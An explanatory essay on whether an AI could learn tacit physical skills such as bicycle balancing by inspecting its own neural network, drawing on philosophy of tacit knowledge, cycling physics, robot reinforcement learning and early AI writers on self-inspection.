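# Could a general AI learn tacit physical skills by inspecting its own computations?

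## What would it mean to learn a physical skill by looking inward?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can say how they do it, and nobody can look into their own brain to find out. An artificial neural network, by contrast, consists of numbers in a computer's memory, and a program with the right access can read, copy or change any of them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a general enough AI could learn physical skills by studying its own computations, whereas a person has to practise. Others answer that present networks do not understand themselves and only optimise whatever task people set them.

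Riding a bicycle is one physical skill a robot can learn. In *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*, Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe a 23.5-kilogram robot they built around a child's push bike, with a heavy movable "head" in place of a rider. It has no kickstand or spinning stabiliser, so it stays up only by steering, driving its rear wheel and shifting its weight. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) trained the same robot to ride, hop, jump onto metre-high tables and do front flips.

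Each of those skills is stored in a policy, a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Here the policy is a small neural network. Fifty times a second, it receives the bike's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, and the positions and speeds of the joints, and outputs targets for the motors. It also receives a record of its last action, but nothing else about its own workings. Fahmi and colleagues trained the jumping policy for 30,000 rounds in a simulator. They trained the flip policy for 15,000 rounds and gave it a reference motion to copy.

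Now suppose the robot, or a more general AI controlling it, could also see everything happening inside the network. Could it skip some or all of the practice?

### Skills that people cannot explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in a 1966 book that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already used the bicycle to make this point in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Polanyi thought this ignorance was partly built in, because a rider relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and attending to the acts themselves spoils the performance. But he claimed only that people can ride without anyone knowing how they balance, and he thought someone might well find out. This leaves open the possibility that a learner with a better view of itself could work out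 how it balances.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing how to do something, such as swim or play the piano, and knowing that something is the case. He wrote, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). The same entry gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Some philosophers reply that know-how is factual knowledge held in a practical form. If they are right, it seems easier to get from reading about a skill to having it.

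For bicycles, the gap between description and skill is wide. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* lists what a book can tell a beginner (pedals, gears, spokes, steering by leaning, good behaviour in traffic) and points out that none of it helps anyone learn to balance. The article also reports the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's stronger view that skill depends so much on having a body that machine learning could never produce expert behaviour. That view is now hard to maintain about bicycles, because Fahmi and colleagues' robot got up off its back, jumped on and off a table, did a flip and lay down again in more than 20 consecutive trials. This shows that a machine can have the skill, but how it could acquire it is a separate question.

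Engineers met the same gap when building machines, and they call it Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers like an adult, and very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but couldn't do the cat task until the 2010s. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Perception and movement are hundreds of millions of years old, abstract thought is recent, and the old skills run so smoothly that people do not notice the work. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calculated that a person uses tens of billions of neurons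 to do about one digit of arithmetic a second, and that the same brain rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second, would have outperformed early computers a millionfold.

The value of Moravec's paradox as evidence is disputed. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested it and that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers find interesting. He says they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, which leaves only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that computer vision was a favourite example until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012, using ideas that mostly predate Moravec's book. His criticism seems right when the paradox is used to make predictions. The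 paradox describes where engineers got stuck, but it gives no reason to think that machines can never acquire physical skill, or that self-inspection is the way to acquire it.

### How a network learns

A neural network inspecting its own computations would have two kinds of numbers to examine. Weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network does. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while it handles one input.

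The smallest possible network for steering a bicycle could have a single weight, *w*. It multiplies the bicycle's lean in degrees by *w* to get a steering angle. If *w* is 1 and the bicycle leans by 2 degrees, the network steers by 2 degrees. The weight stays in memory, while the steering angle is an activation, which the network replaces when the next sensor reading arrives.

Suppose the right correction would have been 6 degrees. Training needs an objective, a formula that scores how well the network did, and a simple one is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², which is currently 16. Gradient descent then asks how the score would change if *w* moved slightly. The slope of this formula is 4(2*w* − 6), which comes to −16, so a larger *w* means a smaller error. The procedure moves the weight a little way against the slope:

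new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the network steers by 3.6 degrees. One more step takes *w* to 2.28 and the steering to 4.56 degrees. After enough steps, *w* settles at 3, which gives the right answer. A real network has many weights in several layers, and gradient descent computes a slope for each one and adjusts them all together.

The bicycle robot had no teacher to supply the right steering angle. In reinforcement learning, the method Fahmi and colleagues used, the policy tries actions and a formula hands out rewards for the results. The objective is to make the expected total as large as possible:

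*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Fahmi and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand. They favored reaching the goal and moving in a decent style, and penalized jerky motion and excessive torque. If the robot fell or drove a motor past its limit, the attempt ended immediately and the policy lost the rest of the reward it would have received.

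All of this happens to the network from outside. Gradient descent is a separate program that reads the weights, calculates the slopes and writes back new weights. During training, the bicycle policy also had a second network, a "critic", which estimated future reward using noise-free information about the simulated world that the policy never received. The finished policy's weights hold the result of this training but no record of how it produced them.

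The program that trains a network already has full read and write access, meaning it can see the network's weights and activations and change the weights. It uses this access thousands of times without any understanding of bicycles. Anyone who expects an AI to gain a great deal from the same access has to explain what the AI would do with it that gradient descent does not.

### The unlocked-brain argument

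The usual answer is that the AI would understand what it read. This line of thought has no settled name, so it is called "the unlocked-brain argument" here. It has four premises.

1. Human brains are closed to their owners: people cannot observe the computations behind their own skills.
2. An AI can read its own computations, because every weight and activation is a number in memory.
3. What an AI can read, it can understand.
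4. What it understands, it can reproduce.

Self-inspection is any use a system makes of information about its own weights, activations or training history. An AI could learn by self-inspection the tacit skills that people must practise to acquire.

The forum post *Humans don't understand how we do most things* comes close to this idea. It argues that every skill must have some algorithm behind it, because the universe is consistent, and that people mistake many of these algorithms for intuition because they run them subconsciously. Once someone understands an algorithm, the post claims, putting it into software is trivial. It adds that computers have no consciousness, and therefore no division between conscious and subconscious awareness. A commenter objected that people teach driving, yoga and drawing all the time, by instruction and feedback, although nobody has fully documented how any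 of them works. This is a fair objection to the idea that a skill must be fully understood before one person can help another acquire it. The remark about consciousness is also flawed, because a computer with no subconscious can still have parts that lack access to one another. The bicycle policy, for example, cannot inspect its own weights.

Premise 2 describes what a computer makes possible, but it is false of many actual systems until someone does the engineering work of connecting the network to its own numbers. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

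*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can feasibly work out what it does and why that is useful, then write their own code to do the same. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) This supports the idea of learning by looking inward, because if people can do this with brains, which are hard to measure, it should be easier with a network whose every number is recorded. But the argument is about scientists working out what a circuit is for. It doesn't show that a system will understand a circuit just because the circuit is its own.

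Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that step. In *In-Sight*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked the reader to imagine watching the signals in their own brain while walking and talking. He thought the signals would make no sense to them, because data are useless without at least the beginnings of a theory, and that seeing every detail might make things worse by overwhelming the observer. He also expected the parts of a mind to use such different internal codes that few of them could understand one another. His best evidence was biofeedback, in which people see or hear their own body's signals. It often helps them control muscles and glands that they normally cannot, but it never shows them how the underlying circuits work. Still, these people gain some control by looking inward without that understanding, so perhaps a machine could get part of the benefit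 described in the argument even if premise 3 fails.

The sceptic applies all this to current technology and argues that present deep networks do not understand themselves. They optimise within the setup that people give them (the data, the objective, the simulator, the learning rule), and when the setup is bad they fail until a person repairs it. Fahmi and colleagues had this problem when they trained the jumping policy. They placed the simulated robot inside a raised ring with its goal outside, so that it could only get there by jumping. With a ring of one fixed height, training never converged on a working policy. The engineers fixed this by starting on flat ground and raising the ring each time the robot succeeded. On the sceptic's view, the understanding was the engineers', and letting the policy inspect its own weights would have added nothing.

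The bicycle example supports the sceptic only about systems of this type, because the policy had no access to itself and no general ability to reason about what it might find. A seed AI, a hypothetical AI built from the start to understand and rewrite its own program, would satisfy premise 3 by design. Whether a system produced by ordinary training could satisfy it is an empirical question.

### Recovering, moving and gaining a skill

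Part of the disagreement comes from the word "acquire" in the conclusion, which covers three different goals: working out explicitly how an AI performs a skill it already has, transferring a skill to another system or body, and gaining a skill that no system has yet. The answer may well differ for each.

Recovery is the most natural use of self-inspection, because the skill is already in the weights and only has to be made explicit. A good candidate is the "shimmy-turn" of Bokser and colleagues' robot, which turns on the spot by repeatedly using the mass of its head to step the front wheel sideways. Nobody designed this move; it emerged in training. Fahmi and colleagues likewise noticed that their robot climbs onto tables with a snake-like motion. After studying the robot's path, they suggest that this motion reduces the upward thrust needed and softens the landing. A system that could read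 the policy itself might be able to confirm or correct that interpretation, but this depends on premise 3.

If a new body matches the old one closely enough, a skill can be moved by copying the weights, and no one has to understand them. Bokser and colleagues moved policies from the simulator to the physical robot without retraining, whereas people cannot copy a skill such as cycling to one another. Moving a skill to a different kind of body is harder. There are large libraries of recorded human movement for training humanoid robots but almost none for robot bicycles, and Fahmi and colleagues note that adapting motions from other bodies to their robot is difficult. An AI that understood a skill might be able to separate what belongs to the physics of balance from what belongs to one particular machine, which copying alone cannot do.

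When no system has a skill, there is at first nothing to inspect. A network's weights are typically random numbers before training, so studying them won't reveal how to ride. Once learned, a skill can extend somewhat beyond its training. The policy that Fahmi and colleagues trained on single tables also crossed two in a row, with a success rate of 67 percent. It could not cross three, so they trained a new policy on pairs of tables, and that policy crossed three in half of its attempts.

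An AI might instead rehearse mentally. Moravec predicted in 2000 that later generations of robots would learn very quickly by rehearsing in simulations of the world that they kept tuned to reality. But rehearsing on an imaginary bicycle is still practice, and it can be no better than the simulator. Fahmi and colleagues needed to know how their robot's soft wheels behave on impact to build their simulator, so they dropped the real robot and measured what happened.

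## Why can people ride a bicycle without being able to say how?

The unlocked-brain argument starts from the premise that people can't inspect their own brains. If that is the only reason they can't explain their skills, a machine that can inspect its own computations may not have the same problem. But some skills might be inherently hard to explain, and better access wouldn't help with those. Bicycle riding is a good test, because a few researchers have worked out what riders do and compared it with what riders think they do.

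Cyclists normally start a turn by steering the wrong way. To go right, a rider turns the front wheel a little to the left, which carries the tyres out to the left and makes the bicycle fall to the right. The rider then steers right to catch the fall, and that is the part people notice. Wet tyres on a dry road leave a clear trace of the swerve. Doyle (1987), in *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, asked ten regular cyclists how they start a turn. Nine said they rotate the handlebars in the direction they want to go, and the tenth said he leaned that way without turning the bars. Even someone who wrote a popular cycling handbook described steering the wrong way first only as a special way of turning quickly.

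This part of the skill is tacit only in a weak sense, because people can state it in a sentence and check it by riding through a puddle; balance is a harder case.

### A formula for balance

Polanyi gave a rule for keeping a bicycle upright, which Gourlay (2005) quotes in *Tacit knowledge*. The rule is that a cyclist who is tipping to one side must steer a curve towards that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean.

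The rule comes from balancing two turning effects. Suppose a bicycle and rider have mass *m*, their centre of mass is a distance *h* from the tyres' contact with the road, and they lean at an angle γ from upright. Gravity tips them further over with a torque of *mgh* sin γ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If they are also riding a curve of radius *R* at speed *v*, the road pushes the tyres towards the inside of the curve with a force of *mv*²/*R*. This force acts at the ground, below the centre of mass, so it rotates the bicycle back towards upright. The lean holds steady when the two torques are equal:

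*mgh* sin γ = (*mv*²/*R*) *h* cos γ

The mass and the height cancel, which leaves

tan γ = *v*²/(*gR*), or 1/*R* = *g* tan γ/*v*²

The curvature, 1/*R*, measures how sharply the path bends. For small angles, tan γ is nearly proportional to γ, which gives Polanyi's version.

At 3 metres per second, a gentle riding speed, a bicycle leaning by 5 degrees has to follow a curve with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At 6 metres per second, the radius for the same lean is about 42 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples it. If the wheels are a metre apart, the front wheel has to turn roughly 5 degrees from straight at the lower speed and less than 1.5 degrees at the higher one.

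A beginner who knows all this will still fall off. They would have to judge their lean to within a degree or so, estimate their speed, do the calculation and set the handlebars just as precisely before the lean changed. The formula also describes a steady turn, whereas a beginner is already falling. Doyle points out that balancing the two torques only stops the fall from getting faster. The bicycle keeps tipping at the speed it has picked up, so the rider has to steer more sharply than the formula gives, then ease off before the bicycle falls the other way.

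Beginners also ride slowly, and the formula is least useful at low speeds. At 1 metre per second, a 5-degree lean requires a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, which is shorter than the bicycle. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the force from cornering becomes too weak at very small speeds, and a force that the rider produces by the movement of turning the bars takes over.

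### What riders do instead

To find out what riders do, Doyle built a bicycle without the features that make an ordinary one partly steer itself, so any movement of the handlebars had to come from the rider. Two blindfolded people each rode it six times for a little over 20 seconds, while instruments recorded how the bicycle leaned from side to side and how the handlebars moved.

When the bicycle tipped to one side, the riders turned the bars toward that side at a matching rate, 60 to 120 milliseconds later. This alone accounted for 70 to 86 percent of the bar movement. The riders also gave the bars a short push whenever the lean grew too large. Doyle had told them not to bother correcting the bicycle's direction, and they were unaware of doing so. A simulated bicycle that followed both rules wobbled almost exactly as the real one had.

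So there is a fairly complete description of slow, straight riding, and it is simpler than Polanyi's, with no radius or squared speed. But a person cannot use it as an instruction. The delay is well under the 200 milliseconds or so that researchers had taken as the minimum for a deliberate reaction, and Doyle found that the balancing responses "remain quite opaque to the conscious mind" even in someone who thoroughly understands them.

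Gourlay uses Doyle's work to argue that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists balance, and that the real rules remained tacit after Polanyi thought he had stated them. This seems too harsh, because steering towards the fall does keep a bicycle up, and Doyle's riders did that. The evidence Gourlay quotes is about how riders begin a turn, not how they balance. But Gourlay is right that riders do not follow Polanyi's formula. It describes the path a leaning bicycle must take, and nobody had shown that anything in the rider calculates it.

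Part of a physical skill may also lie outside the brain. Above a certain speed, an ordinary bicycle steers toward the side it is falling to because of the shape of its front fork, so the bicycle does some of the balancing. Gourlay reviews the dynamic systems approach to movement research, which treats the human body in a similar way. It holds that people switch from walking to running because of how their nerves, muscles and skeleton work together, without any stored program for switching. The approach has trouble explaining learning, such as how race walkers train themselves not to break into a run. But if it is even partly right, a perfect reading of someone's brain would miss the part of the skill that lies in their legs or their bicycle.

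### A controller with two neurons

The mathematician Matthew Cook found that riders could say something useful about balance if he asked at the right time. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) describes a simulated bicycle made of four rigid parts: two wheels, a frame and a front fork. A controller could apply a twisting force, or torque, to the handlebars. It received the bicycle's position, heading, speed, handlebar angle and lean, but not its masses or exact proportions.

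Cook first tried to ride the simulated bicycle with a keyboard and a picture on the screen. Although he could ride a real bicycle, he had to learn this one from scratch. He suspected a bug in the simulator because he had to push the bars left to go right.

Other people learned to ride it too, and Cook tried to extract their skill in two ways. One was to record a ride and look for correlations between the quantities, which gave him "surprisingly little." The relationship that mattered, between the torque on the bars and how quickly the lean was changing, was in the data, but nothing marked it as important. The torque also correlated with how fast the bicycle was turning. This looked like the solution at first, but it had cause and effect backwards, because a controller has to set the torque in response to the lean.

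Cook also asked the riders to describe what they were doing. They had just been through the experience of learning, so they could describe it reasonably well, and they had all arrived at much the same method: pay attention to the lean and control that. He turned their descriptions into a network with two neurons:

desired lean = σ(*c*₁ × (desired heading − heading))

handlebar torque = *c*₂ × (desired lean − lean) − *c*₃ × (rate of lean)

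The function σ limits its output so that the target lean is never too large. The designer chooses the constants *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃.

Suppose *c*₁ is 0.5, and an upright bicycle needs to turn 20 degrees to the right. The first neuron outputs a desired lean of 10 degrees to the right. The second neuron pushes the bars to the left, which makes the bicycle fall to the right. As the lean approaches 10 degrees, the push shrinks, and the *c*₃ term slows the fall so that the bicycle does not lean too far. Halfway through the turn, the heading is 10 degrees off, so the desired lean drops to 5 degrees and the bicycle starts to straighten up.

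Polanyi's formula helps explain why lean is the right thing to control. A bicycle on a curve changes its heading at a rate of *v*/*R*, which the formula shows is equal to *g* tan γ/*v*. At 3 metres per second, a 5-degree lean turns the bicycle by about 16 degrees every second, and a larger lean turns it faster. Cook's network uses this connection between leaning and turning without representing the reason for it. The network contains neither *g* nor the speed, and Cook deliberately avoided giving it any laws of physics.

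The network worked almost immediately, over a range of speeds, and the exact values of the constants made little difference. It could steer through a series of points that Cook had drawn with a mouse. None of the human riders had learned to travel in a precise direction, though Cook acknowledges that they might have with more practice.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had earlier taken a very different approach. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they used reinforcement learning to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Cook writes in his abstract that after 1,700 practice rides the program still could not ride in a straight line. Later in the paper, he says it needed thousands of rides to learn not to fall and thousands more to reach the goal. Children learn the basics in a few hours of practice, according to Doyle.

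The comparison is a little unfair to Randløv and Alstrøm. Their program had to discover how to ride from rewards alone, whereas Cook's network needed no practice because people had already practised and told Cook what to build. Still, the comparison suggests that a good description can replace a lot of practice if the recipient can act on it directly. Unlike a child, a computer can set a torque from two equations.

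Cook also tested a controller with complete access to the simulator. At every step, it simulated each of three actions (push left, push right or do nothing) until the bicycle crashed, then picked the best. When Cook scored it on staying upright, it almost stopped and spun the handlebars in circles. When he rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, and when he rewarded a straight path, it rode straight and fell over. The controller could predict the result of each push but lacked a useful measure of good riding. Because it had access to a simulated world and not to its own workings, this is only indirect evidence about self-inspection.

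The simulated bicycle has no rider to shift weight, its tyres never skid, and its front wheel can spin full circle without hitting the frame or tangling a cable. People steering it by keyboard could not feel it tipping, so they had to control the lean deliberately instead of relying on the fast reflexes Doyle measured. That may be why they could describe their method so well. The network does nothing to reduce the wobbles that appear in slow riding or sharp turns. Cook thought reducing them would probably require a third neuron.

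Even so, the result is evidence against a strong form of premise 1, because the riders had enough access to their own skill to name the one quantity that mattered, and Cook could supply the rest. It also raises a doubt about premise 3, that an AI can understand whatever it can read. Cook wanted a computer to find such a network by itself, but his statistical attempts were "not very successful," and he concluded that the program would need a model of what causes what. Doyle did derive a rule from recordings, but only after removing the bicycle's self-steering, so that the rider alone moved the handlebars. Doyle also remarks that an observer needs some initial theory even to choose what to record. Minsky had made much the same point about people who could watch the signals in their own brains.

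### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

These cases suggest that "tacit" covers several obstacles. The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if someone made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a summary of Collins's book. Collins adds, in a reply to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), that there is no deep reason why this knowledge goes unexplained. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear.

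Collins's own example is a type of laser that British laboratories tried to copy in the 1970s. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes his finding that no scientist managed to build one from written sources alone. One electrical lead had to be short, and scientists who copied a working laser copied the short lead too, without knowing that it mattered. Steering left to go right seems to be the same kind of knowledge, since a friend or a wet road can reveal it.

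Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains, and balancing a bicycle is Collins's main example. No person can ride by Polanyi's formula, but Collins argues that a robot with much faster reactions might, so balance is "not quite so tacit after all." He makes the same point with cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. The physics of balance would be the same there, but a bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple, so a rider would have more time to follow instructions.

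This is the best support for the unlocked-brain argument from the study of tacit knowledge. If bicycle balance is tacit because of human limits, a learner with different limits may be able to make it explicit. Doyle's rule and Cook's two equations suggest that Collins is right about this. However, Doyle measured other people from the outside, and Cook relied on riders who had already practised, so neither result came from a system examining itself.

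Thornton objects that Collins is describing the task of riding rather than anyone's knowledge of it. Thornton argues that whether a person's knowledge is tacit should depend on how that person grasps the task, and that it would be odd if a robot in a laboratory could make a distant cyclist's knowledge less tacit. This is a good objection if the question is what cyclists know. But the unlocked-brain argument asks whether a different kind of learner could put the skill into explicit form, and that depends on the nature of the task.

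Collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to one person's body, is less helpful to the argument. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee." A cyclist in a busy town needs it to know when a driver's pause means "go ahead", how close is rude, and which rules the locals ignore. Collins thought a robot could balance a bicycle but saw no way to build one that could make these judgments.

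Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, doubts that tacit knowledge is collective. He argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret one another can explain the same facts. If he is right, each cyclist's tacit knowledge is in that cyclist's head, and someone could in principle find it there.

Collins's pessimism about machines has also proved partly wrong. Driverless cars handle city traffic, and language models have picked up many unwritten conventions. But they learned to do this by training on records of what people do. An AI that had never encountered traffic would have nothing in its weights about what a driver's pause means in Naples. So whether or not collective knowledge is a separate kind, an AI has to get it from people before it can find it by inspecting itself.

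### How much access people have

People can also perform a skill worse when they pay attention to how they do it. Collins notes that skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they first learned. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002), experienced golfers putted less accurately when they monitored their swing than when they listened for a tone. Experienced footballers likewise dribbled worse when they kept track of which part of their foot was touching the ball. With their weaker foot, though, they did better when they attended to it than when they were distracted, so the harm seems to come with expertise.

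Describing a skill after performing it can also impair later performance. In *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance*, Flegal and Anderson (2008) asked golfers to putt and then spend five minutes either describing their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task. Skilled golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts to return to their earlier standard as those who had done the other task. Less skilled golfers showed no such impairment.

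Masters (1992), in *Knowledge, Knerves and Know-How*, tried to keep beginners from forming rules. Some learned to putt from written instructions, while others had to call out random letters as they practised, which left them little attention for working out a technique. Under pressure, the learners who had called out letters kept improving, while those with instructions did not.

These experiments show that people perform worse when they use verbal knowledge to supervise a practised movement. The experiments don't show that the knowledge is false or that a skill cannot be described. A person has to putt and inspect the putting with the same brain at the same time. A computer might not have this problem, since a program can examine a saved copy of a network while the original keeps working.

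Sometimes even accurate knowledge gives people no control. Doyle discusses experiments in which the psychologists Lee and Lishman had people stand in a room with swinging walls, which moved back and forth by 6 millimetres every four seconds. The participants were told to ignore any movement, but they swayed along with the room and reported that they had kept still. Even Lee and Lishman, who knew exactly how the apparatus worked, could not avoid being fooled.

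Instruments can get around some of these barriers. In an experiment that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026, Alex Armengol-Urpi and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to sort more than 120 images into two groups without telling them the rule. Each image had one shape on the left and one on the right, and only one side mattered. The team tracked where the volunteers looked. To measure attention as well as gaze, they also made the two shapes flicker at different rates, too subtly to notice, and used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to see which flicker the volunteers' brain waves followed.

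At first the volunteers attended to the whole image. As they got better at sorting, they shifted their attention towards the side that mattered, but when asked, they said they were still looking at everything. The researchers then showed them maps of their own gaze and attention, and their accuracy improved further. Some of that gain may have come from extra practice, since they had already been improving. What they had learned without realizing it was also simple, because it was only which side to look at. Nobody has yet shown that a map like this can teach balance, although Armengol-Urpi is now studying glassblowing and table tennis.

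Other researchers have used a scanner to train the brain more directly. In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011) first taught a program to recognise the activity that striped patterns at different angles produced in each volunteer's visual cortex. The volunteers then lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, without knowing what controlled it. The disc grew when their brain activity resembled the response to one particular angle. After several days, they were better at recognising stripes at that angle, though they had seen no stripes during the training and did not know what they had been learning.

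This method, called decoded neurofeedback, is the closest human equivalent to the unlocked brain, and it only partly supports the argument. The volunteers did not practise with the stripes, but they still had to practise producing the right brain activity by trial and error, using a computer's score of that activity as feedback. The method is also very coarse, because a scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons.

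## Why would a machine that can read itself learn what people cannot?

Decoded neurofeedback gives people a blurred view of their own brains and no way to edit them. A program with full access to a neural network can read it exactly and edit it. The writers who first argued that this difference matters mostly worked before deep learning and imagined AIs that programmers would design by hand. They wrote very little about physical skill, so readers have to assemble the case for the unlocked-brain argument from their remarks on other subjects.

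### A sense for code

The fullest version comes from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later became known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He divides a mind into five levels: code (neurons, in a person), senses such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People perceive only the top levels. They can remember a birthday party, for example, but not their hippocampus encoding the memory. Yudkowsky also lists processes that people can neither notice nor deliberately adjust, including "skill reinforcement." He doesn't elaborate on this item, which is the one relevant to physical skills. When a cyclist improves, something in the brain strengthens the movements that worked, and the cyclist doesn't control this process.

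He attributes this to evolution. The older parts of the brain evolved when no animal could deliberate, so natural selection couldn't favour giving deliberation access to them. Modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years by his count, which is too short a time to evolve complex new machinery. If he is right, premise 1 is true because of how humans happened to evolve, and a designer could give an AI the access that humans lack.

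Yudkowsky's seed AI would be able to read itself from the start. He expected it to be capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement can make the AI better at finding the next one. He wanted to give it a "codic modality", a sense for code as vision is a sense for light. Human programmers lack this sense, and he compared them to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time.

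In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) had already described how a machine might perceive code directly, through a "codic" sense. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program goes through it line by line and, unless the program is very small, loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. A codic sense would pick out features of the code as the eye picks out edges, so a missing safety check would stand out. One way to build it would be to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and treat the results as a picture of what the line does. Yudkowsky stressed that this sense would only perceive code, and that the rest of the mind would have to work out what the code is for and write better code.

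This works less well for a bicycle policy, because the skill is in the weights, and the code can be the same before and after training. Yudkowsky's trick with sample inputs still works on weights, since a program can feed the policy a thousand lean angles and record which neurons respond. But unlike the tic-tac-toe code, the weights have no programmer's plan behind them for a reader to rediscover. In criticising theories of intelligence, Yudkowsky remarks that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. The remark applies just as well to an AI with a complete printout of its own weights.

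Another machine advantage on Yudkowsky's list is more relevant to physical skill. People deliberate slowly but perform skills quickly, and a cyclist who has read Doyle's rule for balancing cannot turn it directly into a reflex. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could combine deliberation and skill, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search programs and plug them into his intuitive view of the board. An AI that worked out Doyle's rule could write it as a short program and run it as fast as balancing requires. This is good support for premise 4, that an AI can reproduce what it understands.

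Yudkowsky is much more cautious about premise 3. He expected a weak AI to understand only small parts of itself, and only where programmers had given it a clear measure of success. He adds that it would have the same difficulty with any complex system, so it gets no special insight from the fact that the system is itself. He then sets out four stages of understanding:

1. The AI can speed up its code without changing the method, as ordinary software tools already do.
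2. It can see that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose.
3. It can trace a simple measure of usefulness back to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones.
4. It can connect a general understanding of intelligence with its own thinking, source code and stored data.

Language models now routinely manage the second stage with ordinary code, though in 2002 he considered it out of reach. To learn to ride by inspecting itself, an AI would need something like the third stage applied to its weights, because it would have to connect "stays upright" with particular numbers.

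### What should a robot know about itself?

John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp and helped found the field of AI, asked in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) what a robot would need to know about its own mind to be useful. He defined consciousness of self as a program having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. He reported that some abilities people lack had already proved feasible and useful in limited settings, although no program had everything he wanted.

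In a book review, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) wants a robot to observe the positions of its moving parts, keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, and observe how it came to hold its beliefs. He also wants it to be able to answer questions like "Why don't I believe P?" Such a journal would help a robot learning to ride, since it could look up what it had tried before each fall.

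McCarthy's *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) comes close to stating premise 2. He writes that programs can have "much greater powers of self-awareness than humans have" because a program can have access to every part of the machine's state. But he stops short of premise 3, because he says that neural states cannot express what a person or robot knows. He wanted robots to observe intentions, hopes and beliefs, which last longer than any neural state and which a robot could write down as sentences in logic. He mentions skills only as facts about what someone can do, such as speaking a little Russian and French but no Spanish. A robot built to this plan would know that it can ride and that it is riding now, but not necessarily why steering left had just kept it up.

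His closest example to motor skill is a program that drives a car while a higher-level program monitors and modifies it. He also describes a program that supervises a theorem prover written by somebody else. The supervisor's programmer knows little about how the prover works, but the supervisor can detect when the prover produces too many redundant results and restart it from different conditions. A robot could use the same arrangement to detect that it keeps making one mistake and change what it practises. This would be real self-inspection, and it would require hardly any understanding of the policy.

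Mathematics sets only mild limits on what a program can learn by examining itself. McCarthy (2006) points out that such a program could find many of its bugs, such as conditions under which it would divide by zero. Alan Turing proved that no program can always correctly decide whether a version of itself with unlimited memory will ever halt, but riding a bicycle doesn't require answering that question.

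A less familiar but seemingly more important limit is that the machine may not contain the information it needs. In his paper on conscious robots, McCarthy says that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from its memory and must look for information elsewhere. A robot that has never ridden anything ought to conclude this if it inspects its own weights to learn how to ride a bicycle.

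### Experts and digital minds

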